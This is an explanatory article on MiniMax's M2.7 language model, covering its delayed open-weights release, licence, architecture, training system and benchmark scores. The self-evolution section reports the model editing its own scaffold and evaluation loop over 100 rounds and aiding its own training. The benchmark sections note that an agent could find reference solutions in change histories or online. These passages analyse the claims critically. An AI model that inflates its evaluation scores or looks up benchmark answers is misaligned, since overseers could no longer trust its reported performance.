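# MiniMax M2.7: weights withheld in March 2026, published in April

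## MiniMax, open weights, and what happened from March to April 2026

The Shanghai company MiniMax announced its large language model M2.7 on 18 March 2026. It presented M2.7 as a model for writing software, doing office work and running as an agent, which uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Anyone could download the earlier models in the series, but M2.7 was at first available only as an online service. Some observers concluded that MiniMax, and perhaps Chinese AI companies in general, had given up on free releases. *MiniMax closes its weights as China’s open-source era fades* (ciw.news, 2026) called the change a strategic U-turn. Then, on 12 April, MiniMax put the model files on the download sites Hugging Face and ModelScope, under a licence that forbids commercial use without the company's written permission.

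### Weights, API access and open source

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its developer chooses the function's structure and then trains it by having computers repeatedly adjust billions of numbers until the predictions are good. The final numbers are the model's weights. M2.7 has 228,689,764,864 of them, according to *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7*, a reference entry from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies AI computing. Most take up one byte each, so the whole model is a little under 230 gigabytes. That is too much for an ordinary PC, but a single good server can handle it. *MiniMax M2.7* (2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, lists four of the company's H100 processors as the test hardware. Running the files takes only a general-purpose program, and the model card (the description that accompanies a model on Hugging Face)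 recommends three free ones.

A company can also keep the files private and sell access to the model. Customers send text to the company's servers through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, and pay by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their main models this way. The API is usually easier for someone who just wants answers, since they don't have to buy hardware or install anything.

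The trouble with an API is dependence. M2.7 drew so much traffic after its launch that MiniMax slowed users down at peak hours, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax open-sources self-evolving M2.7 model* (2026). A customer with the weights can host the model on machines of its own, or pay one of the hosting providers that run published models and compete on price and speed. (Other services did offer M2.7 in March, among them the marketplace OpenRouter, but their customers could not get the files either.)

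Keeping data private is a second reason to want the files. A downloaded model can run on a computer with no internet connection. Every question to an API leaves the customer's premises, and for a bank or a hospital that may be enough to rule a model out. VentureBeat, a technology news site, pointed out on launch day that MiniMax is subject to Chinese law and that M2.7 could not yet run offline, which would make it hard to sell to Western companies in regulated industries. The American cybersecurity firm Dragos gave that worry some support in November 2026, when it said that users' prompts and confidential information were leaking from MiniMax's cloud servers.

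Downloaded weights can also be changed. In fine-tuning, a user continues the training with their own examples, such as a firm's past support tickets, which slightly adjusts the weights so that the model does the firm's work better. When the M2.7 weights came out, NVIDIA published recipes for this and for reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained using scores for its own attempts. Some API providers sell fine-tuning too, but the altered model stays on their servers. Hobbyists more often want to shrink a model. They round each weight to fewer bits, which lowers quality somewhat but saves a lot of memory. One user of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models at home, called M2.5 the best model that fits in about 150 gigabytes after such rounding, according to the digest of forum posts in Latent Space's *MiniMax 2.7* (2026).

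Downloaded weights also don't change. A provider can update or retire a hosted model, and a product built on it may suddenly behave differently. With open weights, a company can keep the version it tested its software against for years, and a researcher can give colleagues the exact model that produced a result. For anyone with a finished product, this stability may be worth more than the freedom to modify the model. Companies that had built on MiniMax's earlier models because they were open would now have to reassess the risk of relying on MiniMax, ciw.news argued.

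"Open weights" and "open source" mean different things, though journalists often treat them as synonyms. A model has open weights if anyone can download them, whatever the licence permits. It is open source if its terms let anyone use, study, change and share it, including for profit. M2.7 has had open weights since April 2026, but it has never been open source in this sense because its terms ban unlicensed commercial use.

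Some people define open source more strictly and require the training data as well, a test hardly any large model would pass. The European Open Source AI Index's *Minimax-M2.5* entry lists published weights for the previous model, M2.5, but no sources for its training data. In a discussion of M2.7 on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one user refused to call even freely licensed weights "source" because nobody can retrain a model from scratch with them. Another replied that weights serve the purpose of source code because they are the form in which people actually modify a model. Both have a point, and the disagreement is older than M2.7.

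Companies and journalists use the words loosely. In its announcement of 18 March, MiniMax (2026) ranked M2.7 highest "among open-source models" on a test of office work, though it had not yet published the weights. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, put "Open Model" in its headline that same week. On the model card released with the weights in April, MiniMax reported the same test result as the highest among open-weight models, which was by then the accurate term.

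### The company

Yan Junjie, a former vice president of the Chinese computer-vision company SenseTime, started MiniMax in December 2021 with Zhou Yucong and other SenseTime researchers. The company began its research in January 2022, which probably explains why ciw.news and others give 2022 as the founding year. The name comes from the minimax algorithm, a rule for choosing moves in a game against an opponent.

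MiniMax's first successes were consumer apps. Glow, released in October 2022, let people in China invent characters and chat with them, and had nearly 5 million users by February 2023. It disappeared from Chinese app stores later that year, and MiniMax brought the idea back as Talkie for foreign markets and Xingye for China. Hailuo AI followed in March 2024 and became best known for generating video. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued over it in September 2025, alleging that it infringed the copyright in their characters. MiniMax also makes models for speech and music. Alibaba led a $600 million investment in March 2024 that valued the company at $2.5 billion, and Tencent and the games company miHoYo have also invested.

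ciw.news reports that the products together reach 27.6 million monthly users in more than 200 countries. Over 70% of revenue comes from outside China, with roughly 20% from the United States. These shares include revenue from chat apps and video, so they are weak evidence of how many foreign businesses build on MiniMax's language models. Still, with so many customers abroad, MiniMax has more reason than most of its Chinese rivals to care about buyers who will not send their data to a server in China, and publishing weights is one way to win them.

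MiniMax listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange on 9 January 2026. It sold shares at HK$165 and raised about $620 million, with Alibaba and Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund among the investors that committed money in advance. Small investors applied for 1,837 times the shares on offer to them. The shares opened at HK$235.40 and closed the first day at HK$345, 109% above the offer price. Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), a Beijing rival that makes the GLM models, had listed the day before. About two months after gaining public shareholders, MiniMax released M2.7, the first model in the M2 series to appear without its weights.

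### What MiniMax had published before

The M2 series began in October 2025, when MiniMax released the weights of M2 under the MIT licence, which is very permissive and allows commercial use. *Open-Weights Coding Leader*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that M2 scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently. That was the best result for any open-weights model at the time, ahead of two other Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3.2 at 57 and Kimi K2 at 50. The best closed model in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 69. Most people abroad who knew MiniMax knew it for chat characters and video clips, so the result changed its reputation considerably.

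M2.1 and M2.5 followed, again with downloadable weights. M2.5 had a modified MIT licence, which adds a condition about displaying the model's name in commercial products. MiniMax announced M2.5 on 12 February 2026, and NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M2.5 Overview* (2026) gives the same date for the release on Hugging Face. A repository's date does not prove that the public could open it then, but Latent Space (2026) reported the weights as released in its issue covering 12 and 13 February. The wait was therefore a day at most, which shows how soon users had come to expect the weights after an announcement.

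*MiniMax M2.7, a Frontier-Class Reasoning Model, Is Going Open Weights* (2026), from AI Productivity, a small news site that rewrites announcements, wrongly suggested that M2.5 had also needed some time between launch and open release. On that basis, it said the M2.7 weights might be only weeks away. That prediction was correct, but the gap of more than three weeks was new with M2.7.

MiniMax had withheld the weights of other models before M2.7. ciw.news called M2.7 "the company's first proprietary model", which was correct as of March only within the M2 series. MiniMax launched its first text model, abab1, in April 2022 and was still releasing new versions, the abab 6.5 series, in April 2024, without publishing the weights of these models. Its Hailuo video models were also closed. The company's first large language models with open weights were the MiniMax-01 line in January 2025, followed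 that June by M1, a model for reasoning over very long texts.

When M2.7 appeared, MiniMax had been publishing its main language models for about fourteen months, after keeping them closed for almost three years. It had sold closed video models throughout. Openness was a fairly recent policy for one part of the business, so a return to closed language models would have resumed the company's older habit rather than abandoned a long-held principle. Withholding the weights was still a real break for developers who had built on M2 and M2.5, and they were the people most likely to notice.

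### From the announcement to the download

On 16 March, two days before MiniMax announced M2.7, users of X spotted the model in the company's documentation and on DesignArena, a site that compares models, and MiniMax quickly took it down, according to *MiniMax M2.7 发布* on the Chinese site lmlearning.cn. MiniMax ended its 18 March announcement by directing readers to MiniMax Agent (the company's own assistant), the API, and a subscription for programmers. It mentioned the open-source release of OpenRoom, a small demonstration program, but did not say whether it would release the weights of M2.7.

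On launch day, lmlearning.cn noted that MiniMax had not announced an open release and that it was unclear whether one would come. VentureBeat called the model "proprietary for now", though it also saw a sign that Chinese startups were moving towards closed models, with Zhipu's GLM-5 Turbo as the earlier case. MiniMax published the weights in April.

Four days later, on 22 March, Skyler Miao, MiniMax's head of engineering, posted on X that open weights would arrive in about two weeks. The post's identifier encodes the time of posting, 13:43 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). elizaOS's *Daily Summary for 2026-03-22* (2026), a digest of AI posts, included the news within an hour and a half and counted 45 mentions of the subject. *r/LocalLLaMA Daily Update (24h, 2026-03-23 JST)* (2026) listed a thread announcing that M2.7 would have open weights, and a day later *r/LocalLLaMA Daily Update (24h,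 2026-03-24 JST)* (2026) listed another with the two-week estimate. Miao's post was public and easy to find, but it came from one senior employee, gave only an approximate date and didn't specify a licence.

The weights were still missing on 5 April, two weeks after 22 March. AI Productivity's *MiniMax 2.7 Open Weights Still MIA Two Weeks After Announcement* (2026) complained that people plan hardware and software around such promises, and found no official explanation for the delay. The article also said the model had been on Hugging Face without usable files since late March, but later evidence dates the repository to April.

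The ciw.news article dates from the same days. It quotes a share price from early April, at least ten days after Miao's post, but does not mention the promise to release the weights. It was correct that developers could not download, fine-tune or host M2.7 at the time. But it presented this as settled policy, although the head of engineering had already described it as temporary. It also drew repeatedly on VentureBeat's report but left out the qualification "for now".

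MiniMax uploaded the files around 9 April. A copy of its Hugging Face repository from 15 April shows the upload as six days old, and the hosting provider Featherless, in *MiniMax-M2.7* (2026), lists the model as published on 9 April. The public could not yet see the files. Companies often upload files to a private repository and make it public later, and a user in a discussion on MiniMax's Hugging Face page linked to a version of the licence from six hours before the public release.

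Sources give two dates for the release. NVIDIA gives 11 April. CnTechPost writes that MiniMax announced the release on Sunday, which was 12 April, and lmlearning.cn's *MiniMax-M2.7* (2026) has an update of 12 April reporting that the weights were out and commercial use was barred. Time zones explain the difference. Hisokawa (2026), in *MiniMax M2.7 Brings 230B-Parameter AI Model to NVIDIA Infrastructure*, reported the release at 01:37 on 12 April, and a reprint of the article shows 09:37, which matches the eight-hour difference between UTC and China time. So the weights were out by 09:37 on Sunday in Shanghai, when it was still 18:37 on Saturday in California, where NVIDIA has its headquarters.

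If both dates are right, MiniMax opened the repository between midnight and 9:37 on Sunday, China time. 12 April is therefore the sensible date for a Chinese company's release, though American sources that give 11 April are also right. The release came three weeks after Miao's post instead of two.

CnTechPost reported that several partners had M2.7 running on the first day, including NVIDIA, the hosting provider Together AI, and the Chinese AI chip makers Huawei and Moore Threads. They may have received the files in advance. They may also have had little to do, since M2.7 runs on the same model code as M2.5. By then, Hugging Face users were reading the licence, and on 13 April Ryan Lee, a MiniMax employee who had pushed internally for the release, defended the licence's terms on X.

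## How M2.7 is built and what part it took in its own development

M2.7 could run on M2.5's code because the two models have the same architecture. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report MiniMax published in May after releasing the weights, describes that architecture. According to the report, M2.7 has 229.9 billion parameters (weights) and uses 9.8 billion of them for each token. Running the model requires enough memory for all the parameters, but its speed depends largely on the number used per token.

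### One token's path through the model

M2.7 is a mixture-of-experts model. It keeps most of its weights in small sub-networks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token, whereas an ordinary language model uses all its weights for every token. M2.7 has 62 layers with 256 experts each, and every token passes through 8 experts in each layer.

Suppose the word "licence" is a single token in the model's vocabulary of 200,064 tokens. The model looks the token up in a table and gets a list of 3,072 numbers, which each layer then modifies in two steps.

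The attention step brings in information from the earlier text. The layer turns the list into 48 "queries" and compares them with "keys" stored for every earlier token. When a query and a key match well, the layer adds more of that earlier token's "value", another stored list. This lets the layer use the words before "licence" to distinguish a software licence from a driving licence. Six queries share each key and value, so the model stores 8 pairs per token in each layer instead of 48.

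Next, in the expert step, a small component called the router scores each of the 256 experts for this token. The model adds a learned correction to each score, so that the same few experts aren't always chosen, and picks the eight highest. Each of the eight reduces the token's 3,072 numbers to 1,536 and expands them again. The model adds the eight results to the token's list, giving more weight to the experts with higher scores. The other 248 experts are not used. The choice may be completely different in the next layer or for the next token. Training determines what each expert responds to, and nobody assigns them subjects. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a probability for every token that could come next.

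The dimensions SemiAnalysis lists for the model are enough to check MiniMax's figures. Each expert consists of three tables of 3,072 by 1,536 numbers, or about 14.2 million weights. The experts in all the layers total 224.7 billion weights, 98% of the model. In each layer, a token uses 113 million weights in eight experts, 44 million in attention and just under 1 million in the router. That makes 158 million per layer and 9.8 billion over 62 layers, which matches MiniMax's figure. Turning the final list into probabilities uses another 0.6 billion weights, which the 9.8 billion doesn't include. The published files hold 228.7 billion weights, slightly fewer than the 229.9 billion in the technical report, a difference too small to matter to users.

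MiniMax chose many small experts over a few large ones after a test on smaller models. It trained two models on 500 billion tokens each, both with 17.8 billion parameters, of which 2 billion were active. One used 2 of 32 experts at a time and the other used 8 of 128. The second scored 24.1 on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 19.6 for the first, and 32.5 on a programming test, compared with 29.7. It scored only 0.4 points higher on general knowledge. A likely reason for the gains is that small experts can be combined in more ways. There are 496 ways to choose 2 experts from 32, and about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 8 from 128.

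The company was more conservative about attention and kept full attention in all 62 layers. Full attention compares each token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation in long texts, so many developers limit some layers to nearby tokens. When MiniMax tried this, both designs scored 99 on one word-finding test at 32,000 tokens, but at 128,000 tokens the limited design scored 72 and full attention 90. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, considers the decision to keep full attention the clearest thread in the report, because MiniMax judged the architecture, training data, agent software and serving system together. Raschka adds that a design needing less computation is less attractive if it weakens the model on long texts or prevents a server from reusing computation for text that many requests share.

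MiniMax trained the base model on 29.2 trillion tokens of web pages, books, academic papers and code. The main phase used the first 19.9 trillion. Over the remaining 9.3 trillion, MiniMax mixed in better data and longer documents, and raised the length of text the model could handle from 8,000 tokens to 192,000.

During this training, MiniMax also added small modules that predict several tokens ahead. The main model can check these predictions all at once, which is faster than writing the tokens one by one and gives the same quality. But the published weights apparently don't include these modules, since the parameters in all the other parts add up to exactly the published count of 228,689,764,864.

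### Cheap to run, hard to fit in memory

To generate each token, a computer has to read every weight the model uses for that token from memory, and for a single user this reading usually limits the speed. At one byte per weight, M2.7 needs about 10 gigabytes per token, so a machine whose memory delivers 500 gigabytes per second could generate at most about 50 tokens a second. If M2.7 used all its weights for every token, the limit would be about two tokens a second.

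When a company serves many users at once, their tokens need different experts, so the server fetches most of the model at every step, but the users share each fetch. The server still saves on arithmetic, since each token takes about 20 billion multiplications and additions instead of 460 billion. NVIDIA puts the active share at 4.3% and credits the design with keeping running costs low.

None of this reduces the memory M2.7 needs, because the router picks experts only when a token reaches a layer, and it may pick any of the 256. If the experts stayed on a disk, the computer would have to load about 7 gigabytes for every token, which would take a fast disk about a second. Programs can run the model this way and save time by keeping frequently used experts in memory, but it is too slow for an agent that writes thousands of tokens per task.

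The memory needed for the weights is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, M2.7's 228.7 billion parameters take 457 gigabytes. *MiniMax-M2.7 - How to Run Locally*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that makes compressed versions of models, gives the same figure. MiniMax's own download is about half that size because it uses 8 bits for most weights. At 4 bits each, the weights would take 114 gigabytes.

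Real 4-bit files differ from the calculated size because their makers store some parts of the model in more bits than others. Unsloth's recommended version is only 108 gigabytes, so it must store some weights in fewer than 4 bits. NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M2.7-NVFP4* takes up 140 gigabytes, or almost 5 bits per weight on average. The table lists the minimum hardware for holding the weights. Its figures for NVIDIA's data-centre chips, the H100 (80 gigabytes of memory) and the H200 (141 gigabytes), come from Spheron, which rents out such chips, and its figures for Macs come from Unsloth.

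| Bits per weight | Parameters × bytes | Actual files | Data-centre chips | Mac |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 457 GB | 457 GB (Unsloth) | 4 H200 or 6 H100 | none listed |
| 8 | 229 GB | about 230 GB (MiniMax), 243 GB (Unsloth) | 2 H200 or 3 H100 | 256 GB of memory |
| 4 | 114 GB | 108 GB (Unsloth), 140 GB (NVIDIA) | 1 H200 or 2 H100 | 128 GB of memory |

Besides the weights, the model stores keys and values in memory for every token of the conversation. Each key and each value has 128 numbers, so 8 pairs in each of 62 layers at two bytes per number take about 254 kilobytes per token, or 254 gigabytes per million tokens. This is close to the 240 gigabytes per million tokens that MiniMax's deployment guide allows. One conversation of 200,000 tokens needs around 50 gigabytes, almost half as much as the whole 4-bit model. The guide therefore recommends more hardware than the table does. It suggests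 four processors with 96 gigabytes each, enough for 400,000 tokens across all users, or eight with 144 gigabytes each for up to 3 million.

People can run the 108-gigabyte version at home on expensive computers sold in shops. Unsloth reports 15 or more tokens per second on a Mac with 128 gigabytes of memory, and 25 or more on a PC with 96 gigabytes of RAM and a 16-gigabyte graphics card.

Compression makes the model somewhat less accurate. Benjamin Marie, whose results Unsloth quotes, tested compressed versions of M2.5 on 750 questions. M2.5 should behave much like M2.7 because it has the same architecture. The best of Unsloth's 4-bit versions scored 6 points below the original and made 22.8% more errors, and several others made a third more errors than the original. The difference may be hard to notice in a chat, but it probably matters more for an agent that takes fifty steps in a row,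 since each step can go wrong.

Hobbyists and researchers can run a somewhat weakened M2.7 on a single powerful computer, and the licence allows them to do so freely as long as they don't make money from it. Companies with a proper server can run it at full quality for many people, but most would need MiniMax's permission.

### Forge, and what separates M2.7 from M2.5

Pre-training gave the M2 models their general knowledge. MiniMax credits most of their practical ability to later training, above all reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat the choices it made in its better attempts.

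For this, MiniMax needed a huge number of tasks that a computer can grade. It collected many of them from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and propose changes to it. Typically, an agent rebuilds a project as it stood before somebody fixed a bug, and the model then has to fix the bug itself. Its solution must pass tests that failed before the original fix, without breaking tests that already passed. MiniMax made further tasks from the same projects, for instance by adding more bugs or asking the model to write the test instead of the fix. The collection covers more than ten programming languages.

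A system called Forge runs this training. It separates the agent program that works on the task, the server that runs the model, and the trainer that updates the weights. The agent program sends its requests to the model through a gateway, and Forge records the model's inputs and outputs. Forge needs no other information about the program, so MiniMax could train the model in hundreds of different scaffolds without rewriting them.

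Scheduling is difficult because one attempt may take seconds and another hours. If the trainer waits for attempts in strict order, a single slow one holds up everything. If it takes whatever finishes first, it gets mostly easy tasks early on and hard ones later, which makes training unstable. With 1,000 attempts in the queue, Forge compromises by letting the trainer use any finished attempt among the next 300, but nothing beyond them until the oldest are done. When many attempts begin with the same text, Forge processes the shared part only once, which MiniMax reports makes training up to 40 times faster.

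The model earns reward for solving the task, for tidy behaviour along the way (such as writing tool requests correctly), and for finishing quickly. Raschka thinks the reward for speed is easy to overlook. It encourages the model to run several independent searches or commands at the same time, which can shorten the wait for an answer even if the number of tokens stays the same.

MiniMax was using Forge before M2.7. *Forge* (2026), a company post from 13 February, credited the system with M2.5's abilities. M2.7 also has the same architecture as M2.5. Hugging Face counts 13,880,064 more numbers in M2.5, evidently because it included the scaling factors for that model but not for M2.7. The 8-bit format stores exactly that many scaling factors alongside the weights, one for each 128 by 128 block. The maximum text length in the configuration file rose by 4%, from 196,608 tokens in M2.5 to 204,800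 in M2.7.

The two models therefore differ almost entirely in the values of their weights, which further training changed. MiniMax added new kinds of training tasks, including building whole software projects from a description, and M2.7 improved most on tests of such projects, web research and spreadsheets. The technical report does not make clear whether MiniMax continued training from M2.5 or went back to the base model. Someone who already had M2.5 on a server could switch to M2.7 by doing little more than replacing the files.

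### More than 100 rounds on a scaffold

MiniMax advertised M2.7's role in its own development as the main novelty. In the announcement, the company called M2.7 "our first model deeply participating in its own evolution". MiniMax uses "self-evolution" for several activities that differ considerably in how directly they affect the model itself.

In the best-known example, MiniMax gave M2.7 an internal scaffold for programming and told it to improve a model's results. A scaffold is a program that runs a model's commands, returns the results and keeps its notes. An agent needs one because a language model on its own only produces text. Without human help, M2.7 read the records of failed tasks, planned a change, edited the scaffold's code, ran the evaluation, compared the new score with the old one, and kept or reverted the change. It repeated this cycle more than 100 times.

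The changes that MiniMax reports include loop detection. For example, if the records showed that the model had run the same broken command twenty times in a row, M2.7 might plan a check for repetition, write it into the scaffold and run the evaluation again. The check would stay if the score went up. M2.7 also wrote more specific working instructions. According to the newsletter Daily Dose of Data Science, one of them was to look for the same mistake in other files after fixing a bug. M2.7 also searched for better sampling settings, which control how the model picks each token from its list of probabilities. One of these, temperature, determines how often the model takes a less likely token, and two others discourage repetition.

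The gain came from changes to the scaffold and the settings. The weights stayed the same, so the model itself didn't become more capable. Downloading the model doesn't provide the gain, since MiniMax describes the scaffold as internal.

MiniMax reports that performance rose by 30% on its own tests. It does not give the starting score or say whether the 30% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. From a starting score of 40 solved tasks out of 100, a relative increase of 30% would give 52, while a rise of 30 percentage points would give 70.

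A more serious problem is that M2.7 apparently chose its changes using the same tests that MiniMax then used to measure the gain. If a model solves half the tasks in a 100-task test on average, its score will vary by about 5 points from run to run by chance. Somebody who makes 100 changes that have no effect and keeps the best score will end up with around 62, which looks like an improvement of about 25%. With 1,000 tasks, the apparent improvement shrinks to about 8%. MiniMax has not published the number of tasks, and it reports no check on tasks that M2.7 had not already used. Some of the gain is probably real, because stopping an agent from getting stuck in a loop is obviously useful, but nobody outside the company can tell how much. MiniMax also did not compare M2.7 with a human engineer or with a simple program that tries out settings automatically.

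### A share of the research work

M2.7's part in the daily work of MiniMax's reinforcement-learning team was closer to the training of its own weights. A researcher discusses an experiment idea with the agent, which looks up earlier research, prepares the data and starts the training run. During the run, the agent reads the logs, investigates odd measurements, fixes code and adjusts the configuration. People plan the experiments and make the important decisions. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, an internal version of M2.7 wrote the scaffold for this work without any code from humans.

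The agent's work can change the model's weights, but only indirectly. If the agent fixes a fault in the training code, the run produces different weights than it otherwise would have. The training algorithm still calculates those weights, and M2.7 doesn't edit them directly. The model that helps with training is also an earlier version than the one that training produces.

MiniMax estimates that M2.7 handles 30 to 50% of this work. The figure is hard to interpret because the company doesn't say what it counted. It could be hours saved for researchers or steps completed by the agent, which may well have been the easy ones. Even if M2.7 did its share instantly, the team would work only about 1.4 times as fast with a 30% share and twice as fast with 50%. In practice the gain is smaller, because people have to check the agent's work and wait for training runs. Raschka notes that both the 30%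 gain and the 30 to 50% share are internal measurements, which MiniMax doesn't describe in enough detail for anyone to reproduce. He still finds them noteworthy because the model was working on infrastructure that later training runs use.

The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that OpenAI had recently made similar statements about its own model, GPT-5.3 Codex. OpenAI's team had used early versions of that model to find bugs in its training, manage its deployment and evaluate test results.

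### The machine-learning competitions

MiniMax's most transparent evidence comes from MLE Bench Lite, a public OpenAI benchmark of 22 machine-learning competitions like those the website Kaggle holds for people. In each one, the agent gets data and must train a small model to make predictions, such as what a picture shows. The agent wins a gold, silver or bronze medal if its result would have ranked high enough among the human entries.

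M2.7 had 24 hours per competition, one modest NVIDIA A30 processor, a command line and web search. After each round it wrote a short file of notes and a criticism of its own result, and used both to decide what to try next. MiniMax then took the version that had done best on practice data and scored it on separate test data. This is a clear advantage over the scaffold experiment, because M2.7 could not choose its answer by the final score.

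MiniMax ran all 22 competitions three times. In its best run, M2.7 won 15 medals (9 gold, 5 silver and 1 bronze). The average medal rate was 66.6%, which corresponds to 44 medals in 66 attempts, so it must have won 29 in the other two runs combined, and the three results were close together.

In its announcement, MiniMax ranked M2.7 behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at 75.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at 71.2%. The technical report also lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 72.7%, which puts M2.7 level with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in fourth place. These gaps are small. GPT-5.4 won three more medals than M2.7 in 66 attempts, a lead that another set of runs could easily reverse. The improvement over M2.5 is more convincing, since M2.5 scored 51.5%, ten medals fewer than M2.7.

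The result shows that M2.7 can do a good deal of practical machine-learning work without supervision. It is weaker evidence for self-evolution. M2.7 was training other, much smaller models, and its own weights did not change over the 24 hours. It accumulated only notes and code. MiniMax shows that the medal rate rose over the course of the runs, but an agent with more time would usually do better anyway, and MiniMax did no comparison run without the notes and self-criticism. M2.7 may also have found winning methods through web search, since Kaggle participants often publish them and MiniMax does not mention blocking those pages.

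MiniMax nevertheless writes in its technical report that the progress from M2 to M2.7 already reflects self-evolution, though it also credits new training data and Forge. Separating these causes would require training a version of M2.7 on the same data without the agent's help, and MiniMax reports no such experiment. The ten additional medals may come partly from M2.7's work on its own training, or entirely from better training tasks.

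## How M2.7 scored and what it cost

Withholding M2.7 in March 2026 mattered to developers only if it was better, or cheaper to run, than the models they could already download. Those included M2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5, which Artificial Analysis had ranked first among open-weight models in February. MiniMax mainly cited two programming tests, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal Bench 2, as evidence of M2.7's strength.

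### What the two programming tests measure

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can change existing software. Each task is based on two successive versions of a real program, from just before and just after its developers fixed a bug or added a feature. The model gets the earlier version, a description of the problem and a list of requirements, such as the names of new functions. It has to find the relevant code and edit it.

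As in MiniMax's own training tasks, the model's changes must pass tests that the old version failed, without breaking any that it passed. The developers' solutions average 107 lines of code across 4.1 files, and a professional might need hours or days to write one. Of the 1,865 tasks, 731 are public. The others are private, partly so that researchers can check whether models do better on the public tasks than they should.

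Terminal Bench 2 is smaller and more varied, with 89 handmade tasks such as compiling a program, training a model or repairing a badly configured system. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task consists of a written instruction, an isolated computer environment, a set of tests and a reference solution. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes the standard scaffold, Terminus 2, in which the agent sends keystrokes to a terminal, reads the output and decides what to type next. The tests then check the result, and the score is the share of tasks solved.

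### MiniMax's own results

M2.7 solved 411 of the 731 public problems in SWE-Bench Pro (56.22%) and about 51 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2 (57.0%). The table gives these and other results from *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, in percent. A dash means MiniMax lists no score.

| Test | Work | M2.7 | M2.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | changing real software | 56.2 | 55.4 | 57.3 | 57.7 | 54.2 |
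| SWE-bench Multilingual | fixing bugs in nine programming languages | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.8 | 70.5 | – |
| Multi-SWE-bench | fixing bugs in several languages | 52.7 | 51.3 | 50.3 | 49.0 | – |
| Terminal Bench 2 | working in a terminal | 57.0 | 51.7 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 68.5 |
| NL2Repo | building a project from a description | 39.8 | 26.6 | 43.7 | 46.8 | 35.9 |
| VIBE-Pro | building complete applications | 55.6 | 54.2 | 55.6 | – | 41.0 |
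| BrowseComp | finding obscure facts online | 77.8 | 76.3 | 84.0 | 82.7 | 85.9 |
| Finance Modeling Pro | financial spreadsheets | 57.0 | 33.8 | 69.0 | 75.3 | 35.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | very hard academic questions | 28.0 | 19.0 | 36.7 | 41.6 | 44.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | broad knowledge | 81.8 | 85.2 | 89.1 | 87.5 | 91.2 |

MiniMax averaged four runs on SWE-Bench Pro. It used Anthropic's Claude Code as the scaffold for every model except GPT-5.4, which ran in OpenAI's Codex, and it set the rival models to reason at length. M2.7 solved about eight fewer problems than Opus 4.6 and eleven fewer than GPT-5.4. With 731 problems, the choice of problems alone makes each score uncertain by three or four percentage points, so the test can hardly distinguish between these models.

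It hardly separates M2.7 from M2.5 either, since M2.5 scored only 0.8 points lower, a difference of six problems. By MiniMax's measure, anyone who had downloaded M2.5 in February already had nearly all of M2.7's ability at this kind of work.

MiniMax does not seem to have understated its main rival's score. It lists Opus 4.6 at 57.3%, while *Section 6: Capabilities*, an online summary of Anthropic's test results for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives Anthropic's own figure as 53.4%. M2.7 would have beaten Opus 4.6 if MiniMax had used the lower figure.

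A model can also do well on public problems because it saw the solutions in training. To make this less likely, Deng and colleagues chose programs under the GPL and similar licences. AI companies may avoid such code because anyone who distributes a modified version must share its source code. MiniMax reports that it took its GitHub training tasks from projects with permissive licences, which do not include the GPL. The benchmark's programs should therefore not be among those tasks, though they may have been in MiniMax's pre-training data.

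An agent could also find the developers' solution in the project's change history. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) tested its model in an altered version of the official test environment to prevent this. MiniMax doesn't mention a similar precaution.

Even an honest score on public problems may overstate how well a model handles a company's private code. In 2025, GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public problems but only 15.7% of those Deng and colleagues had made from startups' private code. MiniMax has published no result for M2.7 on the private problems.

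On Terminal Bench 2, GPT-5.4 solved about 16 more of the 89 tasks than M2.7, and Opus 4.6 solved about 7 more. MiniMax took some of the competing models' scores from their developers' reports, so the test conditions differed. The 65.4% for Opus 4.6, for instance, comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic kept the benchmark's own time limits, while MiniMax allowed two hours for every task and used a "verified" edition of the tasks from Zhipu's Hugging Face page.

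Such differences can change a score by several points. Anthropic measured OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex at 57.5% in Terminus 2 and 64.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold. But M2.7 scored 18 points below GPT-5.4, and that gap is probably too large for the set-up to explain. Opus 4.6 scored 55.1% at its lowest reasoning effort and 61.1% at medium effort, so M2.7 was about as good at terminal work as Opus 4.6 with little reasoning.

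Elsewhere in the table, M2.7 came closest to its American rivals in repairing code, for which MiniMax had collected many training tasks. It was well behind Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on financial spreadsheets and hard academic questions, and it scored lower than M2.5 on broad knowledge. M2.7 gained most over M2.5 on NL2Repo and Finance Modeling Pro, which MiniMax describes as internal tests, so outsiders have little chance of checking those gains.

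### What outside testers found

Artificial Analysis published its results on 25 March. M2.7 scored 50 on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming and office work. M2.5 had scored 42 a month earlier. The new score put M2.7 in eighth place overall, according to VentureBeat, and level with GLM-5. M2.7 therefore equalled the best model that anyone could download, and it cost less to test. Artificial Analysis paid $176 to run the index on M2.7 and $547 on GLM-5.

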